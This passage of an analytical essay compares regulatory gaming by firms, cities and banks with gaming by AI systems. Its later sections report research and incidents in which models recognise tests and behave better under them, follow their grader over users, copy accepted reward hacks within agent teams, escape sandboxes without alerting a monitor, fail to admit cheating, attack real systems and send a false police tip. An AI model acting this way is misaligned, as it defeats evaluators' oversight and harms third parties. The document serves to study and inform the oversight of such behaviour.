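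*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) proposes using that knowledge. A provider pays a fee to enter the market and chooses a licence, which sets how much it may earn for each possible test result, up to a cap. The regulator designs the licences so that a provider with a non-compliant model can't expect to recover the fee from any of them, while one with a compliant model can expect to profit from at least one. Each provider decides whether to enter, and its choice reveals what it knows, as with the menus of contracts described earlier.

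The simplest licence is a pass-or-fail test. Suppose each attempt costs 15 and a provider that passes earns 250. Taking the test is then profitable only if the chance of passing is above 6%. A test that passes bad models 5% of the time deters their providers, because each attempt brings in 12.5 on average and costs 15. The fee also removes the incentive to submit 20 versions in the hope that one passes, because the provider has to pay it 20 times.

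Singh and colleagues prove that such a mechanism can exactly separate compliant from non-compliant providers if and only if the banned behaviours form a *credal set*, which is a set of probability distributions that includes its own boundary and every mixture of its members. Mixtures must be included because a provider that picks one of two banned models at random for each case has an expected revenue equal to the average of what the two would earn. Neither model's expected revenue covers the fee, so the mixture's can't either. Such a mechanism therefore can't exactly enforce a rule that bans both models but permits the mixture.

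Many sensible rules have this defect. Suppose a model must be more than 75% accurate for each of two groups of people. One model is 95% accurate for the first group and 65% for the second, and another is the reverse. Both break the rule, but a provider that chooses between them at random averages 80% accuracy for each group and meets it. Checklists that require a model to pass every item often have the same problem. Singh and colleagues call worst-group accuracy a suitable requirement in one passage and an unsuitable one in another, and this example supports the second.

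They regard such mixing as a way of gaming the rule. But if the regulator cares only about accuracy for each group, the mixture does comply. Banning all mixtures would also ban any single model with the same results. In this example, a provider could then enter only if its accuracy averaged more than 87.5% across the two groups, which would exclude a model that was right 85% of the time for both. A rule about average accuracy alone avoids this problem, because mixing two models that are at most 90% accurate never produces one that is more than 90% accurate.

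### Experiments with licences

The first experiment demonstrates the loophole. The regulator bans three patterns of results over three possible outcomes, each with probabilities of 35%, 35% and 30% in a different order. A provider mixes the three patterns equally, so every outcome has a probability of one third. The provider's results match none of the banned patterns, so a regulator that checks each pattern separately eventually grants it a valuable licence. Banning mixtures of the patterns as well prevents this.

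The second experiment uses Waterbirds, a set of photographs that a program must sort into land birds and water birds. In the training images, 95% of the water birds appear against water, so a program can do well by looking at the background. The provider that should stay out used ordinary training, which tends to produce this shortcut. The compliant provider used a method that concentrates on the groups with the worst results. The fee was 15 and the cap 250. After 300 calibration images, the compliant provider's licence grew to the cap, while the other's never recovered the fee. The difference came almost entirely from hard images, such as water birds on land.

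This test favoured the regulator. The regulator defined the banned set as mixtures of random guessing and an ordinarily trained model, so it already knew what the shortcut looked like. It also had test images in which half the birds were on the unusual background, compared with 5% in training. A regulator who hadn't thought of backgrounds would have had neither that knowledge nor those images.

The third experiment concerns fairness, and the regulator needs no list of banned patterns. The rates of favourable decisions for two groups must differ by less than 60 percentage points. The provider starts with a stake equal to the fee. The regulator repeatedly takes one decision from each group, and the stake grows if the two decisions agree and shrinks if they differ. The size of each change depends on how much the provider chose to bet.

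In the simulation, one group received favourable decisions 10% of the time. One provider gave the other group favourable decisions 50% of the time, a gap of 40 points, and its decisions differed in half of the pairs. Its best bet multiplied the stake by 1.25 when the decisions in a pair agreed and by 0.83 when they differed, which typically increased the stake tenfold in about 110 pairs. A second provider had a gap of 60 points. Its decisions differed in 66% of pairs, and every bet lost on average. Singh and colleagues found that the first provider entered the market and the second stayed out.

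They also report that a provider with a gap of 50 points stayed out even though it complied. They explain that paired decisions can differ more often than the gap suggests. But at the rates they give, independent decisions would differ in 58% of pairs, which is just within the limit. The provider's stake would grow, but a tenfold increase would take about 2,800 pairs, so slow growth is the more likely reason the provider stayed out.

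Using pairs is a bigger problem at stricter limits. Suppose the rule allowed a gap of only 10 points. A provider that gave favourable decisions to exactly half of each group would have a gap of zero, yet its random pairs would differ 50% of the time and it would lose its stake. The experiment shows that the mechanism can work without a list of banned patterns, but this version would exclude fair providers under any limit that a regulator is likely to want.

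### What the regulator must still observe

Both approaches test outcomes instead of observing the process, and an honest optimiser can pass the test cheaply. A seller that already competes only has to try a random price now and then, and a provider with a good model can expect to get its fee back. The regulator can then refuse anyone who fails to supply evidence, without having to prove misconduct.

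The evidence has to be genuine. The price audit depends on true sales records and a believable range of costs. The licences depend on results from cases like those in real use, including the hard ones, and on the provider deploying the same model the regulator tested. A provider could otherwise get a full licence for a model that behaves well only when it detects a test. The regulator must also control what the provider can gain. If a launch raises a company's share price by more than the fee, the company may enter the market even when it expects to lose money on the licence.

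Betting doesn't avoid the limits of sampling either. Suppose a rule allows one failure in 1,000 uses, with a fee of 15 and a cap of 250. Even a model that never fails needs about 2,800 tests to reach the cap, close to the 3,000 that an ordinary test needs to show with 95% confidence that the model meets the rule.

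## Field studies of pollution and bank regulation

The formal results predict that regulated parties will exploit gaps in what a regulator observes, and more so when they have more to gain. To test this in the field, researchers need a second source of information about what the regulator missed. Economists have found such sources for air pollution in the United States and China, bank loans in Germany and factory emissions in India.

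### Air monitors that run every sixth day

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits particulate matter, the tiny particles in smoke and dust, and requires every county to stay within the limits. Many monitors collect the particles on filters that staff have to fetch and analyse by hand. To save money, the EPA lets hundreds of sites run only one day in six. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou 2021) reports that a site on this schedule costs about $21,000 a year, compared with about $41,000 for one that runs daily. The EPA publishes the dates before each year begins.

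Zou used satellite data to check the unmonitored days. The satellite passes over at about 10:30 each morning and measures how much particles in the air dim the sunlight. The data cover 1,193 sites in 563 counties from 2001 to 2013. Particulate pollution was 1.6% lower on monitored days than on other days, and it did not differ significantly among the five unmonitored days. The 1.6% gap is about as large as the usual difference between weekdays and weekends.

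Little else follows a six-day cycle, so the monitoring schedule is the likely cause of the gap. Zou found no such gap near sites that ran every day, or near more than 800 sites that mostly followed the same calendar but measured pollutants with no legal limit. The gap was 2.1% near 490 sites while they operated, and it disappeared after they closed.

A gap of 1.6% can still change whether a county meets a pollution limit. If pollution at ground level follows the same pattern, the true average is about 1.3% above the recorded one. A county that recorded an annual average of 14.9 micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre, just under the limit of 15 that applied at the time, would have had a true average of about 15.1.

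The gap also varied widely around the average. It was more than 7% when a county's fine-particle level had exceeded 15 in the previous month, but there was no gap when recent levels were far below the limit. A county that breaks the limit faces stricter rules for all its factories, so the penalty depends on total pollution, as an ambient tax does. Local governments have a strong reason to avoid that penalty, and they know the latest readings.

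Zou found one way in which officials may act on the monitoring schedule. Many cities issue warnings on days with bad air and ask people to drive less. These warnings were 10% more likely to begin on a monitored day. That is only about 100 extra warnings out of 6,232, too few to explain most of the pollution gap between monitored and unmonitored days. Large gaps were also more common in counties with many makers of wood products. These plants run at about 60% of capacity and can easily move work from one day to another, whereas coal power stations often run around the clock. Zou has no direct evidence that officials asked factories to move work away from monitored days.

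The monitors ran one day in six. When one closed, pollution rose on the days it would have run and changed little on the others. The monitors had therefore reduced pollution on the days they ran, and polluters had not offset this by emitting more on the other days.

Sites that ran every third day had a gap of less than 0.3%, too small to distinguish from zero. More frequent monitoring may remove most of the gaming. But the EPA often assigns those schedules to more polluted places, so the two groups of sites differ in other ways. Zou also found a significant gap around the three-day sites that were far from any daily monitor. Randomizing the schedule, the obvious remedy, might not work, because staff have to know the dates in advance to collect the filters and local polluters might then learn them too.

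### Monitors that stop when the air is bad

States operate the air monitors that determine whether their own counties comply. The EPA typically lets a monitor miss up to 25% of its scheduled readings each quarter, and it ignores the missing days. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) tested whether monitors stop recording when officials expect bad air. Officials make these expectations public when they issue pollution alerts based on their own forecasts.

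The study began with a monitor on the roof of a firehouse in Jersey City. In September 2013, somebody closed two of the three lanes leading to the nearby George Washington Bridge as political revenge, causing five days of traffic jams. The monitor recorded nothing for 13 days, the longest gap since its installation a decade earlier. The EPA blamed an equipment fault, and the gap did begin three days before the lanes closed. But Mu and colleagues looked at 21 pollution alerts between 2007 and 2014 and found that the monitor's likelihood of producing a reading, usually 88%, fell by 28 percentage points on alert days.

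Mu and colleagues then ran the same test on 1,359 monitors in 167 counties. If each monitor had a 5% chance of failing the test by chance, about 68 would fail even if nobody was cheating. They therefore compared each monitor's record with what it would have shown if the alerts had fallen on random dates, and corrected for the number of tests. They found clusters of suspicious monitors in 14 metropolitan areas. Within a given state, a monitor was 64% more likely to be suspicious if its county already violated a federal standard.

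EPA officials suggested that local agencies may take monitors offline for maintenance so that the monitors are ready when the pollution arrives, and the study cannot rule out this innocent explanation. The record is misleading either way. Mu and colleagues estimated pollution on the missing days from satellite data and nearby monitors. At the suspicious monitors, very high levels were more common on missing days than on recorded days, while at the other monitors missing and recorded days looked the same.

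The EPA could fill in missing pollution readings without establishing anyone's motive. Averages of nearby monitors explain 81% of the variation in the fine-particle readings that exist, but they are available for only 39% of the missing ones. Estimates based on satellites and atmospheric models cover every day. A stricter rule would assume the highest pollution level consistent with the other evidence, just as the price audit assumes the worst about prices a seller never tried. States would then have little to gain from missing readings.

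### Chinese cities and the firms that run their monitors

In China, the central government judges city leaders partly on air quality, and for years the cities reported their own readings. Michael Greenstone, Guojun He, Ruixue Jia and Tong Liu (2022) studied what happened when automatic monitors began sending readings straight to the central government. Cities switched on different dates, so the economists could compare the days just before and after each switch. Reported levels of coarse particles rose by 35% immediately and stayed higher. The new instruments may account for some of the jump, but actual pollution is unlikely to have risen so sharply in so many cities on the day each one switched.

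Automatic monitors still need maintenance, which city governments provided at first. Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, describe officials who sprayed water near the sensors to lower the readings. In Xi'an, officials stuffed cotton or gauze into the samplers, and sometimes removed it when the readings became suspiciously low. In 2016 the central government handed nearly all of the roughly 1,500 stations to six private firms. It chose and paid the firms, and gave each one cities in several provinces, so that none would become too close to local officials.

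After the reform, a city could no longer choose or pay the firm that ran its monitors, but it could buy other things from that firm. Fisman and colleagues examined government purchasing records and found that many cities did. The chance that a city had a contract with the firm assigned to it was 12.5% before the reform and rose by 16.6 percentage points afterward. Only cities whose leaders would be 57 or younger at the next National People's Congress, and so still eligible for promotion, showed an increase.

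After a city signed such a contract, its monitors' pollution readings fell, but satellite measures did not. Fisman and colleagues estimate that collusion in these cities cancelled between 65% and 130% of any improvement from the reform. The false readings may also have affected enforcement. Penalties for air pollution became less common for firms within 15 kilometres of a monitor and more common for distant firms, which tend to be smaller and cleaner. Penalties for noise and water pollution did not change in this way.

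Fisman and colleagues infer these deals from the pattern of contracts and readings, and no document records an exchange. Satellite measures are much less precise than ground monitors, so they could miss a small real improvement. Cities also chose when to sign the contracts. Fisman and colleagues argue that this makes their estimates too low, because a firm may reduce its readings beforehand in the hope of winning a contract.

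### German banks that estimate their own risk

Regulators require banks to fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers have to. Under the older rules, an ordinary business loan needed the same share of capital however risky the borrower was. The Basel II rules, which Germany introduced in 2007, let a bank use its own statistical models to estimate each borrower's chance of defaulting within a year. A lower estimate meant a lower capital requirement.

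Behn, Haselmann and Vig studied the results in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2021), using records of German business loans of at least €1.5 million from 2008 to 2012. Only 45 of the 1,603 banks in the data adopted the new approach, but they made about half of the loans. On loans where the banks' estimates determined the capital requirement, the average estimated default rate was 1.8% and the actual rate was 2.6%.

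That comparison alone could reflect bad luck in a recession. But supervisors approved the banks' models one portfolio at a time, so for several years each bank also had loans for which the bank's estimate did not yet affect how much capital it needed. The banks estimated a default rate of 2.6% on those loans, and the actual rate was 2.2%.

Some firms borrowed from two of these banks at once, one with an approved model and one still waiting for approval. Both banks had to estimate the chance that the firm would default within a year. For the same firm in the same year, estimates that affected capital requirements were 22% to 29% lower than estimates that did not. At the median estimate, correcting this difference would raise the capital requirement by 12.5% to 17.5%.

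The formula that converts estimates of default risk into required capital is steepest for the safest borrowers, so banks gain most by understating the risk of those borrowers. Behn and colleagues sorted the loans into four equal groups by reported chance of default and compared the capital banks held for every €100 of unsecured lending with the capital they would have needed at the actual default rates.

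| Reported chance of default | Actual default rate as a multiple of the average estimate | Capital required by the estimates | Capital required at actual default rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.12% | about 9 | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| 0.12% to 0.39% | 4.5 | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| 0.39% to 1.14% | 2.7 | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Over 1.14% | 1.2 | €13.50 | €14.30 |

In total, the banks would have needed another €34.7 billion, or 76% more, for the unsecured part of these loans.

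Honest banks would produce part of this pattern too, because all estimates contain errors and the lowest ones are more likely to be too low. But honest errors should also make the highest estimates too high on average, and these were too low as well. Behn and colleagues reduced the distortion from honest errors by also sorting firms by the average of their lenders' first estimates. The gap between the two kinds of estimate was then only about 7% larger for firms a quarter of the way up the risk scale than for firms three quarters of the way up. The incentive appears to matter, but much less than the table suggests.

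Differences between banks support the same conclusion. Banks with less capital and banks that relied more on income from lending had more to gain from a low capital requirement, and both reported lower risk than other banks did for the same firm in the same year. Larger banks reported somewhat higher risk than smaller ones, perhaps because they had other ways to reduce their requirements.

The interest rates that banks charged are the best evidence that they knew about the risk. Their average rate was 8.8% on loans where a low risk estimate reduced the capital they had to hold, and 7.9% on the others. The difference remained for loans to the same firm in the same year. A bank that thought a borrower was safer would normally charge it less. However, the credit records do not include interest rates, so Behn and colleagues calculated them from firms' accounts, which was possible for only a small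 share of the loans.

Other findings make deliberate falsification a less likely explanation. Banks did not lower their estimates for existing borrowers when the new rules began to apply to them. Underestimation was worst for new loans. Estimates for loans made in the year after the reform understated defaults in 2010 by about one percentage point more than estimates for loans made in the year before it. Assessing a new loan requires judgement about things that are hard to verify, such as the quality of a firm's managers, and banks had little reason to record bad impressions once doing so raised their capital requirements. This is another example of the multitask result, in which careful judgement is the unmeasured task.

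A bank's risk estimates can also be too low even if it never deliberately lowers them. Suppose five banks honestly estimate a firm's risk, and the one with the lowest estimate offers the best terms and wins the loan. Only that bank's estimate enters the records. Behn and colleagues cannot exclude this *winner's curse*, but it does not easily explain why banks charged higher interest on these loans. They conclude that banks "optimised" the rules, but do not accuse the banks of fraud.

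Earlier versions of the paper made stronger claims. The January 2015 draft stated that the reform had increased the overall credit risk of financial institutions. The 2016 version instead claimed that banks had lower capital charges and higher loan losses. Both reported that estimates fell short of actual defaults by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. The abstract of the version published in 2022 omits both claims and the figure, and says only that banks underreported risk, more so when they gained more from it. The average shortfall in the 2021 data, 0.8 points, is still within the earlier range.

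The narrower claim is easier to defend than the claim that the reform made banks riskier, because to show that, the economists would have to know what loans the banks would have made without the reform. The evidence on losses is also mixed. Banks first recorded almost the same losses on both kinds of loan, at 0.51% and 0.49%, and a clear difference appeared only after they corrected the figures for whole portfolios.

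Behn, Haselmann and Vig (*Model-Based Capital Regulation*, 2025) favour simpler rules, such as a minimum ratio of capital to all assets regardless of risk. A bank cannot meet such a rule by understating its risks. But if every loan needs the same capital, the bank has a reason to choose riskier loans that pay more interest, a complaint that led to Basel II. The latest revision of the Basel rules is a compromise that keeps the banks' models but limits how far they can reduce the capital requirement.

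### Auditors and inspectors in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat requires its more polluting factories to have an environmental audit every year. Each factory traditionally chose and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times and measure its emissions. Audits often sold for less than the measurements cost, so some auditors probably did not take all of them.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative with the state's pollution regulator. The two-year trial covered all 473 factories in two industrial regions that had to have this kind of audit. For a random half of them, the economists changed four things:

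- The factory had to use an auditor chosen at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, large enough to cover the real cost of the work.
- Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditor's measurements without warning.
- In the second year, the auditor's pay depended on how well the two sets of measurements agreed.

Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely placed a factory within the legal limit, many of them just below it. The new arrangements reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time also reported higher pollution under the new one. The difference therefore came from how auditors worked under each arrangement and did not depend on finding more honest people.

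The factories polluted less once the reports became more accurate. About six months after the last audit visit, the economists surveyed all the factories and found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group than among the others. A standard deviation measures how much pollution typically varies, so this is a modest fall. The dirtiest factories cut their emissions most. They had the most to fear from an accurate report because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them.

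Duflo and colleagues introduced all four changes together, so the trial cannot show how much each one contributed. A government that copied only the random assignment might see much less improvement. The Chinese reform also had independent assignment and central payment, but the cities could still reward the firms in other ways. The random checks in Gujarat would have made false readings risky even for an auditor who stood to gain such a reward.

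*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports a second trial in Gujarat, this one of the regulator's own inspections. The trial doubled the inspection rate for a group of factories and required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random. These factories complied only slightly more often. A 2014 version of the study reports that they were more than twice as likely both to be inspected and to be cited for a violation. But the regulator was no more likely to find the extreme polluters.

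The reason seems to be that heavy penalties fell almost entirely on extreme polluters. In terms of Becker's condition, the extra inspections raised the probability of detection for many factories that faced only a small fine, and doubling the chance of a small fine deters very little. The regulator had been choosing its targets more carefully. Half of the factories received less than one inspection a year, while those it expected to be dirtiest might receive ten. In simulations for the 2018 paper, inspections that the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

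This qualifies the case for random inspections, which ignore whatever the agency already knows. The threefold figure comes from a model fitted to the trial, so it depends on the model's assumptions. The same model implies that the regulator had poor information about pollution and that better monitoring would reduce emissions further.

### How well the formal predictions hold

Gaming appeared where the theory predicts, on unmonitored days, in missing readings and in estimates that nobody checked, and there was usually more of it when there was more to gain. The theory is less good at predicting the amount of gaming. The two-world argument leaves out the difficulty of imitating an innocent party. A plant must shift its production, a city must find a contract to offer, and a bank must keep its models plausible enough for a supervisor to approve. These difficulties may be why the average gap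 in Zou's study was only 1.6%, even though every polluter could look up the monitoring dates a year ahead.

Regulators also had some effect with very incomplete information. Monitoring the air one day in six made it cleaner on the monitored days. In Gujarat, three auditor visits a year, with one measurement in five repeated, were enough to reduce emissions. None of these regulators could have worked out the full state of the process from its signals.

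These studies do not show how common gaming is elsewhere, because economists choose cases in which they suspect it and can detect it only with a second signal that the regulated party does not control. That signal may also stop working once regulators rely on it. The satellite in Zou's study passes at about the same time every morning, so if the EPA based its penalties on satellite data, a factory could cut its emissions at 10:30 each day.

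### Why firms may be a poor guide to AI systems

A factory can change its behaviour for an inspection only by stopping machines or moving work, which plants with no spare capacity can hardly do. Software may be able to behave differently in a test just by responding differently to one cue. If gaming stayed small in these studies because switching was difficult, an AI system that can recognise tests might game them far more.

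In other ways an AI system is easier to check. County officials could read the monitoring dates on a public calendar, but an AI system may have only its inputs to indicate whether it is being tested. Testers can also run the same system thousands of times and change only the cue that suggests a test. Nobody can do that with a county or a bank, so Zou had to wait for monitors to close to see what would happen without them.

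Researchers also knew what the counties and banks wanted, so they could predict that gaming would be worst just above a pollution limit or in a bank short of capital, and then look there. It is harder to predict where an AI system would game the rules when nobody knows its goals for certain. Penalties may not work the same way either, because fining a company affects an AI system's behaviour only if the company responds by changing the system.

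The studies are a better guide to the companies that develop AI, because people run those companies. A developer that tests its own models, or chooses and pays its testers, has much the same incentives as a German bank or a factory in Gujarat.

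## Tests and incidents involving AI systems

Santos-Grueiro's theorem describes a safe system and an unsafe one that pass the same tests. It assumes that systems receive some cue that they are being tested and that they act on it. Researchers have begun to check both assumptions on current models. They have also studied whether training produces models that optimise for their grader. The incidents of 2026 show how long developers can take to notice unwanted behaviour.

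### How often models suspect a test

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models before their release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make models possible to oversee are weakening. In 96% of episodes in one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026). Models from other developers do this too. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports that Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore, scored the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 at 60% for evaluation awareness.

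The 96% figure covers only tests, so it doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 can tell tests from real use. If the model also suspected it was being tested in 96% of real tasks, the suspicion would carry no information about which setting it was in, and a model that acted on it would behave equally well in both. If it suspected this in only 20% of real tasks, how often it behaved well could differ between the two settings by up to 76 percentage points.

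Models also make the opposite mistake and treat real systems as part of a test. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* describes a hacking exercise in January 2026 that used an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had told the model it had no internet access, but a configuration error gave it access. The model broke into an unrelated organisation's machine. Only 1% of the blocks of reasoning that Anthropic examined mentioned the possibility that the machine belonged to a third party.

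### Whether suspicion changes behaviour

A model can say it suspects a test and still act as it would have otherwise. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) measured the effect on behaviour using a task designed to tempt models into a shortcut, changing only whether the instructions began with a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line reduced the share of runs in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated from 34% to 7%. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the share fell only from 57% to 53%.

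A tester who used the version with the extra line would have underestimated Fable 5.2's cheating by a factor of about five. But the tester would very likely still have found some, since the chance of seeing no cheating in 50 runs at a rate of 7% is less than 3%. Fable 5.2 is therefore unlike the unsafe system in the theorem, which behaves perfectly under test. The 34% does not measure how often the model cheats in real use, because the runs without the line were tests too, and the model may have suspected this. peralice did the work in a couple of days, used a single task for this comparison and calls the results very tentative.

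Anthropic looks for the same effect inside its models. An investigator with tools for reading a model's internal activity reviews transcripts of safety tests, and a judge scores how much awareness of the test shaped the model's behavior. The score was high enough to indicate an effect on a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of the effect's direction or size. A model that became more careful could get the same score as one that became more reckless.

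Earlier studies mostly found that models behave better when they suspect a test. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), joint work with the evaluation group Apollo Research, examines models that pursue hidden goals while appearing to cooperate. Special training cut covert behaviour in models such as o3 from about 13% to 0.4%. However, The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* reports that recognising the tests was a cause of good behaviour, so part of the improvement may not carry over to real use. Anthropic found a "moderate effect" in the same direction for Opus 4.6, according to Upstox, but judged that its tests could still reveal important problems.

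In the hacking exercise, by contrast, Opus 4.6 did harm because it treated a real machine as part of the test. A regulator therefore can't correct test results by assuming that real behaviour is always worse by some fixed margin. Anthropic acknowledges in its 2026 Risk Report that evaluation awareness makes it hard to determine whether behaviour in a test represents behaviour in use (Kumari, *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*). Models may also recognise tests more consistently than researchers think. In 2025 Anthropic decided not to publish full results from one set of tests of Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model so often recognised that it was being tested (quoted in Willison, 2025).

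### Training that favours the grader

Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which an automated *grader* scores each attempt and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model may learn to do what its developers intend, or to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. The two kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend.

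In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model follows its grader or its users by changing what it had learned about their preferences. They took four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at successive stages of one training run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred double quotation marks in computer code and users preferred single ones. In the other copy's documents, the preferences were reversed. If each copy wrote code in the style its own grader preferred, the model was following the grader and not the users.

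On average across 14 coding tests, the later versions followed the grader more, whether the grader's preference conflicted with the preferences of users or OpenAI's leadership, or with a fictional European law. When two of these others conflicted with each other, the results changed comparatively little during training. The later versions had therefore become more responsive to the grader in particular, not to every authority they had read about.

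Højmark and colleagues then tested the model on a moral choice. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it needed the tool to finish its task. The documents described either a grader that rewarded finishing the task and leaders who wanted honesty, or a grader that rewarded honesty and leaders who wanted the task finished. The table shows how often the earliest and latest versions broke the promise.

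| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

When the documents described a grader that rewarded honesty, the late version of the model broke fewer promises than the early one. An evaluator who tested them only under that condition would have rated the late version more honest, although its honesty depended much more on what it expected the grader to reward. This dependence also grew between versions in a second test, in which the model could succeed only by falsifying reports.

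Højmark and colleagues tested the method by training other models to please a particular party and checking whether the method identified that party. It usually did, but for a model trained to please users, it pointed slightly towards the grader in three of four tests. The trend in o3 was clear in only two of the four main coding tests and mixed in the others. All the o3 results come from one training run, and later safety training might reduce the effect.

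Training models to cheat on tests made them shift further towards the grader's preferred style. The average shift rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

The more favourable Goodhart theorems don't cover a model that follows its grader in this way. Højmark and colleagues detected the tendency only because they could retrain the model.

### Cheating that spreads among agents

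Most tests examine one agent at a time, but companies increasingly run agents in teams. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. About four-fifths of the agents used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Vaid gave each agent a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass, and instructed it not to write code just to satisfy the test, and to stop and explain if it could not complete the task.

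When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's work, 94% cheated once the record showed a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work. A regulator who tested agents only individually would badly underestimate how often they cheat in teams where a cheat has been accepted.

Rejecting cheats did little to prevent further cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Agents then saw the cheats in the record, nearly all marked as rejected, and 59 of the 172 agents (34%) still cheated. In another experiment, cheating fell only from 96% to 68% when agents saw a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance of a teammate's cheat and penalised the teammate.

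Becker's model of deterrence doesn't predict that agents will copy cheats they have seen rejected, because an agent that has just seen a cheat rejected has little reason to expect its own to succeed. Vaid suggests that agents take an accepted cheat as permission, and that any cheat in the record, even a rejected one, also shows them a method that passes the faulty test. It is still unknown whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop the copying.

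Warnings from honest agents worked better if they came early. After the same warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated when the record didn't show whether the cheat had been accepted, and 82% cheated when it was marked as accepted.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. The share of other agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round afterwards to 30% three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for those without one. Cheating neighbours were not assigned entirely at random, so the experiments that changed only the label on a cheat are better evidence that one agent's conduct influences another's.

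The influence did not always last. When the networks moved to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. But agents that had seen an accepted cheat and then went on to a new problem in the same conversation cheated 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had seen an empty record. Models also differed. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat, though Vaid notes that other researchers found an earlier Claude model more prone to copying than an OpenAI model.

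The agents had an unusual temptation to cheat because honest work could never pass, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. But an incident in July 2026 suggests that similar reasoning can occur outside the laboratory. OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environment and attacked systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Redwood Research quotes one agent's reasoning: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cautions that agents probably found the others' messages only if they were already exploring ways to cheat. They may have been looking for a justification, so the incident doesn't show how much the messages changed their behaviour.

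### What monitors detect

Developers can also monitor a model while it works. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines *monitorability* as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Kalman's observability, by contrast, is a property that a system either has or lacks.

AISI gave agents the task of escaping a simulated sandbox, overseen by a monitor that could see their actions but not their written reasoning. With its safeguards switched off, Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of episodes in the weakest sandbox. When it tried, it escaped without triggering an alarm 45% of the time, or in about 16% of all episodes. Earlier models escaped unnoticed in less than 15% of their attempts. According to 凤凰网, the monitor caught nearly every escape that required the most complex actions. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence &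 Trends in AI Monitorability*, conclude from AISI's tests that some properties monitors rely on are weakening faster than they expected.

A model's own account of its behavior is a poor substitute for observing it. AISI put five leading models through 475 cybersecurity test runs each, and every model cheated in some of them. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that when AISI asked the models about the cheating afterwards, they admitted wrongdoing less than half the time. More capable models did not cheat more often, which AISI attributes to differences in training.

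### How late developers noticed

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder while working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The police system flagged the tip as spam, and it never reached investigators. Anthropic found the submission on 28 September, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. The company told the police on 8 October, after technical checks, according to ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題*. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

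Anthropic did not know about the incident for the first 72 of the 82 days between the tip and the call to the police. A law requiring developers to report such incidents immediately would have saved at most 10 days. A regulator that relies on a developer's reports can learn of an incident only after the developer does, and a developer that isn't looking for incidents may take months to discover one.

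The police could not have discovered the cause on their own, because an anonymous false tip from an AI model can look the same as one from a person. Anthropic had a transcript that showed what happened, but didn't examine it until September. Its analysis suggests that Claude was producing example content, not trying to deceive anyone. The long delay can therefore be explained without assuming that the model hid what it did.

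The January break-in by Opus 4.6 took even longer to come to light. Anthropic disclosed it in September, about eight months later. AISI was much quicker when models in its own tests tried to attack real targets between 25 and 28 July. Its security team noticed unusual network traffic and isolated the affected systems within an hour, according to IT-Administrator's *KI-Agenten manipulieren Menschen und schummeln*. Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* adds that AISI published a detailed report within a week of the discovery, but asks why the institute lacked better real-time monitoring.

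Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that the company has since built a program that checks for attempts to escape a test environment, blocks them before they take effect and alerts a human. Anthropic has also suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

### Why the incidents do not give a rate

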